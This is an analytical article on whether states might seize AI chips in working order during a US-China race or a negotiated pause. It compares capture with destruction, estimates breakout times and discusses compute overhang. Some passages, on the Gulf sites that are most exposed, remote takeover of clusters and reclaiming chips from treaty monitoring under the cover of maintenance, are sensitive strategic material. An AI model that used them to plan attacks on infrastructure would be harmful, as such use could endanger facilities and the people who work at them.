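# Crisis stability and the seizure of AI chips in arms races and pauses

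## Standoffs over AI and why chips matter in them

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a confrontation gains by acting first, even if it fears that the other may act. Strategists developed the idea for nuclear forces during the Cold War, and it is now relevant to artificial intelligence too. The United States and China are competing over AI systems that some officials and researchers expect to upset the balance of power between states, and both countries rely on large stocks of specialised chips for this work. An attacker who captures a data centre that houses these chips removes a threat, as it would by hitting a missile silo, but may also become stronger, because the chips still work for a new owner. That second gain has no close counterpart in nuclear strategy, and it changes a state's reasons to act first or wait.

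### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

The usual illustration compares two ways of basing nuclear weapons. Suppose that two hostile states each keep all their weapons on bombers at a handful of known airfields. Whichever attacks first can destroy the other's bombers on the runway, so a state that waits may lose all its weapons within the hour. Even a government that wants no war has a reason to launch as soon as it suspects an attack, and it knows that its rival does too. A false alarm can therefore start a war. Now suppose that both states put their weapons on submarines at sea. A first strike would miss most of them, and the surviving crews could destroy the attacker's cities. Neither state gains anything by striking first or risks much by waiting, so a false alarm can pass without a war. Strategists call this protected ability to retaliate a secure second strike.

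Weapons make a crisis more dangerous when they are exposed to attack. The political scientist James Fearon discusses bombers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He points out that bombers can survive an attack too, if their owner hides them or keeps them in the air. The same aircraft can therefore make a crisis more or less dangerous depending on where its owner keeps it.

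Arms-race stability means that neither side has a strong reason to build up its forces or capabilities in response to the other. A standoff can have crisis stability without arms-race stability, or the reverse. Russia has long had submarines and mobile missiles that no enemy could be sure of destroying. Yet, as Fearon recounts, Russian worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop. The build-up continued even though neither country had gained a reason to strike first. Conversely, if two states signed a treaty limiting each to twenty bombers, all on open runways, they would end their arms race but each would still have a reason to strike first. An agreement on AI chips could fail in the same way if it froze both sides' stocks but left them open to sudden seizure.

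### What training chips do

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and the specialised chips that supply it. Current models consist mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the chips run the model on a batch of text or other data, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat with the next batch. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers. This work is easy to split into pieces that run at the same time, which suits graphics processing units, chips that companies such as Nvidia first built for video games.

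Training a large AI model on a single chip would take far too long, and the largest models do not fit into one chip's memory, so developers link many chips together. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote that training at the frontier of the field already took many thousands of advanced chips. Finished models run on the same sort of hardware, so the size of a chip stock also limits how many copies of a model can work at once. Because stocks mix several types of chip, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, a unit that compares each type with one Nvidia H100. A chip that does the relevant work three times as fast as an H100 counts as three.

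Other ingredients of AI, such as algorithms and trained models, are much easier than chips to share or steal quietly, because a spy can copy them and leave the owner with the original. Chips are physical objects, so a state that seizes them also deprives its rival of them. If two rivals hold 100 units each and one destroys 40 of the other's, the balance becomes 100 to 60. If it captures those 40 in working order instead, the balance becomes 140 to 60.

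Chips can also be roughly counted. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, writes in another essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a chip can carry out only a finite number of computations per second, that few companies can make the most advanced ones, and that large clusters need conspicuous construction and a great deal of electricity. Governments can therefore make informed estimates of each other's holdings. The abilities of AI systems are far harder to compare. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often miss what they are meant to measure. A chip count is the closest AI equivalent to a warhead count, but it is less exact. Brundage acknowledges that a company may run a data centre in another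 country, which blurs who controls it, that the same chips can do very different jobs, and that better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

The production and use of advanced AI chips are also concentrated. According to Brundage, American companies such as Nvidia, working with manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea and with the Dutch toolmaker ASML, produce most of the world's supply, and the chips end up in large clusters. The US government already uses its position in that supply chain to limit China's access to chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence, and that in November the US Commerce Department also tightened access to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. China has ordered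 few H200s while it builds up its own chip industry. Brundage warns that two separate supply chains would make the world's compute harder to track.

Concentrating AI chips in large data centres makes them easier to inspect and easier to attack. A large data centre cannot be hidden or moved out to sea like a submarine, so in a crisis it is exposed to attack much as an airfield is.

A data centre differs from an airfield in how valuable its contents are to a captor. A training chip does the same arithmetic for anyone who can supply electricity, cooling, networking and software, unless it has a built-in lock. Seizure here means taking control of another party's chips while they are still usable, whether by force, by law or remotely. The same versatility allows repurposing, which means switching chips from a permitted or civilian use to a forbidden or military one, whoever owns them. Outsiders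 would have trouble noticing this. Brundage doubts that externally visible signals alone could reveal whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work, but he sees some hope in combining hardware and software checks.

### Races and pauses

The first of two recurring settings is a race, in which both sides build as fast as they can. Barnett and Scher describe one version, a "US National Project" in which the American government hurries to develop advanced AI and establish control over its development worldwide. Some in the US government have spoken in these terms. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They also quote President Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

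The evidence on the Chinese side is more mixed. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. But there is still pressure to go faster. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Beijing has seen calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back, and that Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies were debating. A state that sees a proposal for restraint as a trick to preserve a rival's lead has a reason to build more, and so does the leading state if it expects its rival to catch up. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, and the rival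 responds.

The danger in an AI race comes from time pressure. The state that is behind may fear that the gap will soon be too wide to close, and the state that is ahead may fear sabotage before it reaches its goal.

A pause is an agreed halt or limit on training more capable AI systems. Barnett and Scher favour one, which they call a Halt, to last until researchers can justify confidence that progress is safe to resume. They want governments to build the means of imposing it, an "Off Switch", well beforehand. During a pause, both sides keep their chips but agree not to use them fully, perhaps running existing models on them or leaving some switched off. This creates a compute overhang, a stock of chips held back from their most dangerous use, so progress would be very fast if the restraint ended.

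Each party to a pause must watch the other's breakout time, which is how long a state would need to reach a decisive capability with the chips it controls after breaking the agreement. Seizing chips could both shorten the taker's breakout time and lengthen the victim's. A pause can thus calm the arms race, since neither side is training stronger systems, but still leave the chips as a large and tempting target. Whether a pause is more dangerous than a race depends on how quickly the captor could reach a decisive capability with the seized chips, and on how well the owner can deny them to the captor.

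### Would the leader in AI dominate?

The case that a lead in AI is worth far more than a lead in, say, shipbuilding, and so could justify much greater risks, rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion. This is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Rendall and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems help with engineering and research that yields better systems, which are then more capable of producing the next generation. The improvement may extend to chip design and manufacturing capacity, and better AI also attracts more investment. They regard the heavy use of AI coding agents as arguably an early stage of the process.

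Estimates of the speed-up vary, but some are very large. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that Rendall and colleagues discuss, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At ten times the old pace, a lead of six months is worth five years of ordinary progress. A lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals is called a decisive strategic advantage. The most alarming military version concerns nuclear weapons. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could make a missile defence that stops every missile, or find an enemy's mobile launchers and submarines, which would leave the submarines as exposed to attack as bombers on a runway.

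Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks it unlikely that AI would let a state escape nuclear retaliation. He argues that the state would need either a near-perfect defence or a first strike that disarms its enemy completely. Such a strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to succeed together on the first attempt, with no way to rehearse the whole operation, and no computer could reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender can also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or deliver weapons by routes other than missiles. Even a brilliant weapon design has no effect until factories produce it and military organisations adopt it. To show how little raw superiority can achieve, Fearon cites North Korea, whose economy is tiny beside America's but whose nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Rendall and colleagues report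 that other sceptics expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

Fearon's argument is strongest against conquest. If he is right, invading a nuclear power to capture data centres on its soil would be extremely dangerous, however good the invader's AI. The argument applies less to chips in third countries or to pressure short of taking territory. Fearon concedes that he has no answer if AI could manipulate a country's leaders at will, and that a partial weakening of nuclear deterrence could set off costly and dangerous arms racing.

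Leaders also act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, distinguishes strategic reality from strategic perception. Even if a disarming strike is technically impossible, the fear that a rival is close to achieving one could prompt a preventive attack. Sarah Kreps, in the opening essay, sees the main danger in the uncertain period before very capable AI arrives, when states can misjudge what their rivals have. She concludes that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage draws nearly the opposite lesson, because he expects speed itself to make companies and governments cut corners. The problem of seizure arises if one government merely thinks a decisive advantage is possible, or suspects that the other thinks so.

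### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

The United States and China are discussing AI but have agreed to no limit on its development. At a summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for serious incidents, though it was unclear what would count as a serious incident (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue includes exchanges on testing models but, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), no commitment to slow down. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, China's official account had one line on AI, pledging to keep it "always under human control", and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that both leaders wanted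 humans involved in major military actions. They are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The loudest calls for restraint have come from the American industry. In July, AI staff signed a letter seeking tools to slow AI if needed (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and in September the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). At the end of November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next.

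## How one state could take control of another's chips

No state is known to have captured another's large AI cluster in working order, so estimates of how it could happen rest on where the chips are, who controls the buildings, and what the machines need to run. Besides using military force, a government can take over a foreign company's data centre on its own soil, requisition chips from domestic industry, break in over a network, or reclaim chips it had placed under treaty monitoring.

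### Where the chips are

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, puts the American share of high-performance AI compute in 2025 at around 75 percent, China's at 14 percent and the European Union's at less than 5 percent. That leaves roughly 6 percent, or slightly more, for everyone else, including the Gulf states. A newer estimate based on customs records, in *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, is that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, counting the chips that China makes itself.

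The Chinese figures are less certain than the American ones. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its count of Chinese systems as a lower bound, because China discloses little and the data cover only verified sites. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total, which puts that total near 2 million.

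Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock of AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. The stock is probably much larger by now. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 very large sites, finished or under construction in July 2026, amount to about 12 million H100-equivalents, or some 27 percent of deployed AI compute, which implies a total of around 44 million. Only three of the top 60 sites are in China, and Huawei's centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. An attacker who took all 60 would still miss nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute, although some of the remainder may be in large sites that nobody has catalogued.

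Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and some of it is outside the United States. An American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi is subject to both American and Emirati authority, and neither government can be sure that its orders would prevail. Liu and Turobov (2026) compared the positions of 47 countries and territories in the industry in *AI supply chain country report* and concluded that neither hosting a facility nor being its owner's home state is enough to give a government control.

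### Capture by armed force

Because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, an army could plausibly seize chips only in third countries. The most exposed are in the Gulf. The United Arab Emirates is building a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American companies. The first part, Stargate UAE, will draw 1 gigawatt when complete, and its first 200 megawatts were due to start up in 2026. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, a little over 200 megawatts runs about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, so the first phase in Abu Dhabi could hold a similar number. Latitude Media lists two other Gulf projects, still under construction in spring 2026, that may add more chips. They are a $15.2 billion commitment by Microsoft in the Emirates and a 500-megawatt xAI data centre in Saudi Arabia.

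On 1 March 2026, soon after Iran's war with the United States and Israel began, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the Emirates, and another landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. Amazon confirmed the damage to all three. *Iran's revenge*, an Associated Press report (Chan, 2026), relayed the company's account of structural damage, lost power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. The sites had guards, fences and cameras to protect against intruders, but these could not stop drones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

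The evidence for later strikes is weaker. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* describes a second attack there that spring, on which Amazon declined to comment. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain, but nobody could verify the claim, according to Aaj TV's *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026). The lasting effects are better established. Amazon's data centres in both countries were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

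These sites provided general cloud services, and Iran wanted to damage them, not use them. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), Iranian state media said the Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. The attacks are good evidence that a hostile state can cheaply put a data centre out of action, but poor evidence that it could capture one. They also suggest that a state that had to fight for a data centre might find it too damaged to use.

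To capture a site, a state needs soldiers inside it and, if they intend to stay, control of the surrounding airspace, power lines and water supply. A raiding force might reach a building near a coast within hours and with almost no warning, but it would struggle to carry much away. Nvidia sells the GB200 in racks of 72 that weigh more than a tonne each, so 100,000 of them fill about 1,400 racks. Older designs are easier to move, and Brookings notes that H100s and H200s are portable enough to smuggle, while the WSE-3, a far larger chip from the American company Cerebras, is much harder to steal. Occupying the whole country would give the captor time to run the chips on site, but an occupation would usually take weeks or months of visible preparation, during which the owner could erase data, ship hardware out or break it.

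Few states have the forces to seize another's chips. The United States is better placed than China to do so in the Gulf, because it already has troops at Al Dhafra Air Base, close to the Stargate UAE site. American forces could in principle take control of the chips there to keep them from an invader or from the Emirates themselves. China's military reach is greatest near its own coast, where the main target is Taiwan's chip factories.

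In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the Stargate site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." By September, Emirati officials were planning to protect the campus from missiles by spreading its later phases over several locations, putting some buildings underground and adding air defences, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). Dispersal would also make the chips harder for a foreign army to capture, but it would not stop the Emirati government from taking them.

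### Seizure by the host government

A host government can take over a foreign company's data centre without military force by passing a law, appointing an administrator or sending the police. It could have people in the control room within a day of its decision, and the owner may get little notice. On 30 September 2025, for example, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself power to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen. It announced this only about two weeks later. China retaliated by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November. The case did not involve AI chips, but a government could use similar powers over a data centre.

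The Gulf states have unusual advantages in seizing chips they host. G42, the company leading the Emirati campus, answers to Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother, so people loyal to the state would already be on the site. Emirati officials can also direct the state-owned utilities that supply its power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a host does not have to run the chips to benefit from controlling them. A country or bloc that could credibly take even a few percent of the world's AI compute offline would have bargaining power somewhat like that of oil exporters.

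Seizing the chips would also badly hurt the host, though. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an "asymmetric interdependence" in which the United States needs Gulf sites to expand quickly and the Gulf needs American technology to diversify away from oil. A government that took the chips would probably never receive the next generation, and would put its American military protection at risk. The Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for access to Nvidia chips, so the threat of seizure is likely to grow only if that bargain breaks down. There may also be fewer chips to seize than planners expect. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) valued the region's planned data centres at $153 billion in November, but a warning from President Trump to companies that build abroad had made those plans riskier.

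Companies that rent computing power are more exposed than those that own their chips. Chinese companies that rent from overseas data centres can lose access as soon as the operator closes their accounts, and the US government can press an American operator to do so. The Chinese government would have no data centre to defend or chips to recover, because the companies owned neither.

### Commandeering chips at home

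A government can requisition chips on its own territory faster than it can take them anywhere else, because the power stays on and the staff are already at work. About three-quarters of the world's stock is in the United States, most of it held by a few companies. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put government orders first. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 provides for the requisition of civilian resources. American owners could challenge a seizure in court, as the steel companies did in 1952, when the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of their mills less than two months after it began. A Chinese company would be much less likely to win such a challenge.

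Foreign owners have no special protection from such powers. The United Arab Emirates agreed to invest in Stargate data centres in the United States as part of its deal for American chips, and the US government could take over those data centres too.

A state can alarm its rival by requisitioning chips from its own companies, even though the rival loses none. If two countries each have 100 units of compute and one government diverts all of its companies' chips to a single training project, each country still has 100 units, but that project may now have several times as much compute as before. A government that had lost some clusters to sabotage might do the same with the clusters it had left. The companies might get a few days' notice, but the rival might get none because the switch is so hard to see from outside.

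### Remote takeover

An intruder who takes control of a cluster over a network can use it without going near the building. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's advice to developers, relays warnings from American agencies that state-sponsored hackers are already placing themselves inside critical infrastructure networks to prepare for future attacks. It also notes that data centres depend on control systems that outsiders can manipulate. The United States and China both have capable cyber services, and either might spend months gaining access and then use it within minutes, probably with no warning to the owner.

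Keeping control is the difficult part, because the owner still has the building and can disconnect the network or cut the power once staff notice that the machines are doing someone else's work. A long training run on thousands of chips would be hard to miss, because paying customers would lose their capacity. Remote access is better suited to copying a model or shutting down a cluster at a critical moment. Brookings lists theft of model weights, sabotage and covert manipulation among the main risks, none of which requires lasting control of the hardware.

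### Reclaiming chips from treaty monitoring

Under a pause, a state might keep its chips on its own soil, with seals, cameras or inspectors to confirm that they stayed idle or were used only for permitted work. The state could then take them back by expelling the inspectors and removing the seals. North Korea did this at its Yongbyon nuclear site in December 2002 and restarted the reactor within about two months. Chips could be back in use far sooner, perhaps training again within days if they were still in their racks with power and cooling connected.

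Both the United States and China could do this without fighting anyone. The other side would learn of the breach at about the time it happened, unless the state disguised its first steps as maintenance or a network fault. Inspectors may also not know about some chips. Taking control would be much harder if the chips were in a third country, because the state would first have to persuade or overpower the host.

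### What captured chips need before they can train a model

To use seized chips, a state first needs power and cooling. A cluster seized in place can run only while its electricity and cooling survive, and both are easy to damage, as Amazon found in the Gulf. Chips that are carried away need a new data centre, which is slow to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre typically takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States and 22 in the Emirates, although OpenAI switched on the first phase at Abilene in 13. China would find it easier to absorb captured hardware, since the same researchers think it has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. In the United States, a shortage of power is already delaying new data centres.

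The chips must also exchange data at very high speed, because they constantly combine their results during training. A captor therefore needs the switches and cables that connect the chips, and the software that coordinates them. Without these, small groups of chips could still run trained models, but they could not train a large one.

A state that seized today's chips would face few technical barriers to using them. It would need intact firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions, and passwords or keys for the systems that manage the building and its servers. Engineers with physical access and time can often reset those systems. The chips themselves need no approval from their maker or previous owner. The best evidence for this is the smuggling trade, in which buyers in China appear to have paid billions of dollars for hardware sold without the manufacturer's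 approval. A lock that required regular authorisation would make seized chips harder to use.

Clusters also need constant maintenance. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, unexpected failures interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of faulty hardware. Without spare parts and experienced technicians, a captor would have fewer working chips each week. The local staff may flee or refuse to help, and the war has already made it harder to attract skilled workers to the Gulf. Owners normally replace chips and servers every three to six years in any case.

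Finally, the captor needs code, data and, ideally, the weights of a strong existing model. Any weights left unencrypted on the site would be valuable even without the chips. If there are none, the captor must bring its own or train a model from scratch, which favours states that already have leading AI developers, as the United States and China do. A Gulf government that took over an American cluster would find this harder and would probably do best with an openly published model or a foreign partner. The type of chip also matters. Chinese developers know Nvidia's hardware well, but American engineers at a captured site like Horinger would have to adapt their software to Huawei's Ascend chips.

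### Capturing a factory

A state that seized a data centre would gain a fixed number of chips, which may work within days or months. A captured factory could supply many more, but only if a long chain of foreign suppliers kept serving it. The obvious target is Taiwan, home of TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. China is the only state likely to try. Preparations for an invasion across the strait would be hard to hide, and Taiwan or its allies might use the warning time to wreck the plants.

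Even undamaged plants would probably not run for long. TSMC depends on ASML's lithography machines, the engineers who maintain them, and a steady supply of foreign chemicals and parts. Its finished processors also need advanced memory to be of much use for AI, and most of that memory comes from South Korea. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and the share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Liu and Turobov, who divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements, found that governments tend to overlook materials, packaging and networking equipment, without which the chips are unusable.

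Beijing would also have to weigh the damage to the rest of its economy. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. China could keep any finished AI chips it found in Taiwanese warehouses, but new production would probably stop for China as well as for its rivals.

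## What captured or idle chips are worth

Capturing a rival's chips, unlike destroying them, adds to the captor's own stock. The gain can be large or trivial, depending on which side captures the chips and how many of them it can use.

### Seizure compared with destruction

Suppose that an attacker has a stock of compute A, its rival has B, and the attacker removes a share s of the rival's stock. If the attacker destroys those chips, the ratio of its stock to its rival's becomes

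A / (B − sB)

If it captures them in working order, the ratio becomes

(A + sB) / (B − sB)

The table shows the attacker's ratio if it removes half of its rival's chips, using stocks of 35 and 20 as an example. These are the percentages of the world's compute that the United States and China would have in 2040 under Plan A, a proposed deal between the two countries to slow AI development. The percentages come from *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique that Tom Davidson wrote for the research group Forethought in July 2026. The plan itself comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast.

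| Attacker | At the start | Destroys half | Captures half, but can use only half of those | Captures half and can use them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger side (35 against 20) | 1.75 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Weaker side (20 against 35) | 0.57 | 1.14 | 1.64 | 2.14 |

Destruction alone gives the stronger side most of what it could want. For the weaker side, destruction brings rough parity, while capture brings more than twice its rival's compute. Capture adds exactly 1 to the ratio in both rows, which is a much larger increase for a side that starts at 0.57. An attacker gains more by keeping the chips when its own stock is smaller, because capture multiplies the ratio that destruction would produce by 1 + sB/A. This factor is 1.29 for the stronger side and 1.88 for the weaker.

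Today's stocks are more lopsided. In 2025, about 75 percent of the world's compute was in the United States and 14 percent was in China. If China destroyed 5 percent of the American stock, the ratio of Chinese to American compute would rise from 0.19 to 0.20, which would hardly justify a war. If China captured the same chips in working order, the ratio would rise to 0.25, about a third higher than before. For the United States, capture would gain little more than destruction. Destroying 5 percent of China's stock would raise the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 5.36 to 5.64, and capturing it would raise the ratio to 5.69. An American government that wanted to protect its lead could therefore settle for sabotage, which is much easier than capture.

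Destroying chips in third countries doesn't change the ratio between the rivals if neither was using them, but a state that captures an amount c raises its ratio to (A + c) / B. Under Plan A, 45 percent of the world's compute would be outside the United States and China. If the weaker side captured 10 of those 45 percentage points, it would raise its ratio from 0.57 to 0.86 without directly attacking its rival. The stronger side could do the same and raise its ratio from 1.75 to 2.25.

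### How much to discount captured chips

These figures for capture are upper limits. If the captor can use only a fraction f of the chips, the numerator becomes A + fsB. When f is zero, capture is worth no more than destruction. Damage, missing equipment and a lack of skilled staff all reduce f.

Counting in H100-equivalents adds some error because the unit reflects only a chip's maximum speed. Epoch AI warns that chips also differ in memory, data transfer speed and software reliability. Two stocks with the same count may therefore not be equally useful. The conversion works best for training.

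Chips scattered across many small sites are far less useful for training than the same number in one cluster. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run on chips in separate places was only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model.

Captured chips also lose value over time, and how fast depends on whether the rivals are racing or pausing. IFP, a Washington think tank, finds that older generations of chips have remained in use for frontier training for roughly four years, so captured chips would not become obsolete quickly. Their share of the world's AI compute could still shrink fast. The world's stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, and at that pace chips that made up 10 percent of it when captured would make up only about 3 percent a year later.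 Captured chips are therefore useful in a race mainly to a state that expects a decisive result soon, but they would keep their relative weight for years in a pause that also froze chip production.

### Calculating breakout time

A ratio of stocks does not tell a government how long it has to react. Breakout time does, and a simple version is the amount of computation needed divided by the rate at which the state can supply it:

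breakout time = operations needed / (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

A chip's utilisation is the fraction of its top speed that it achieves in practice, because it loses time waiting for data or for other chips. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s supply 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second. A training run of 10^26 operations would take them 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A million chips would need about 3 days.

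Both chip counts are realistic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google had the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, so 100,000 is about 2 percent of Google's total. All 5 million together would need 14 hours.

Seizing chips can change both sides' breakout times. Suppose two states have 500,000 chips each and a decisive system needs 10^27 operations. Each state is 58 days from breakout. If one destroys 200,000 of the other's chips, the victim's time rises to 96 days and the attacker's stays at 58. If the attacker captures and uses those chips instead, its time falls to 41 days, and its head start is 55 days instead of 39.

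The value of captured or idle chips depends heavily on how much computation a decisive capability would take, which nobody knows. If it took 10^28 operations, 100,000 chips would need about eight years and a million would need more than nine months. A captor that already had a strong model to build on might need less computation.

For very large stocks, the division gives times that are far too short. Each step of training uses the result of the one before, and the chips must exchange data at every step, so developers cannot keep shortening a run by adding chips. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, quotes a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents for the United States in 2032. For that many chips, the division gives 50 seconds to do 10^26 operations.

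The captor may also have to spend time getting the chips to work. Building a data centre from an empty site is slow. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives about four months for the quickest frontier data centre so far and 12 months for the quickest planned gigawatt one. Finke uses the four-month figure to set the notice a member must give before leaving an AI agreement. If a state outside the agreement acquired enough chips and began to build, members could then leave in time to stay ahead of it. A state that took over a running cluster would skip the construction, so members who had to wait four months might be too late.

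### Compute overhang in a pause

During a pause, breakout time can shrink without anyone capturing a chip. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have both stopped improving their AI, with one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. Catching up takes longer than the six-month lag because about four-fifths of the follower's early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. But the follower's compute doubles every six months while the pause lasts. It would need 8.6 months to catch up if it waited a year before cheating, or 5.7 months if it waited two years. Until it cheated, inspectors who compared the two countries' AI systems would see the same gap.

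These figures come from illustrative inputs. Gan does not model the theft of chips, but one variant gives an idea of its effect. At the start of the pause, a follower with as much research capacity as the leader, still six months behind and learning nothing from the leader, would need 4.4 months to catch up instead of 12. A follower that captured enough chips would move towards that position at once.

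Forethought describes a more extreme overhang under Plan A, in which progress in AI software stops around 2030, on the brink of an intelligence explosion, while both countries keep building chips. The extra compute is meant to let developers improve AI by running very large models that reason in readable text, which are probably easier to make safe than smaller models whose reasoning people cannot read. Davidson compares the chips to dry tinder that a city stacks behind its walls while it holds back a fire, because the stockpile becomes dangerous if the agreement fails.

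The size of the overhang follows from the plan's growth rates. Compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (about fivefold) a year from 2030 to 2033, or more than 100-fold in total. Another year at that pace, followed by six years at around 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, gives nearly 100-fold more by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster in 2033, after two tenfold increases, and about 600 times faster in 2040, after four. A process that would have taken a year with the chips of 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

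As chips spread during the 2030s, more companies and countries would have enough of them to attempt a dangerously fast intelligence explosion.

At these speeds, captured chips can determine which side finishes first, but only if they work almost immediately. With the earlier stocks of 35 and 20, if the weaker side would need 14 days, the stronger side would need 9.5 on the same scaling. If the weaker side destroyed half of its rival's chips, the rival would need 15 days and the two would be nearly level. If the weaker side captured that half and switched the chips to its own project at once, it would finish in 9 days against the rival's 15. But if getting them running took two weeks, they would add nothing, because its original chips would already have finished.

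A very fast explosion therefore makes a distant data centre less worth seizing and makes chips already running under friendly control more valuable. A government could divert those chips from civilian work or take them back from monitoring. It would have plenty to divert because, as Epoch AI points out, the leading AI laboratories do not use much of the world's AI compute today.

### Could an explosion be that fast?

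Forethought's figures depend on several assumptions, and the scaling rule is the easiest to test. Gan uses a weaker rule, in which four times the compute only doubles the pace of research. Under that rule, ten times the compute speeds up research by a factor of about 3.2 instead of 5, and the difference compounds over four tenfold increases. The table shows how long a one-year process would take under each rule and under an even weaker one.

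| Speed-up from ten times the compute | After 100-fold growth | After 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (AI Futures Project) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 3.2 (Gan) | 37 days | 4 days |
| 2 (for comparison) | 91 days | 23 days |

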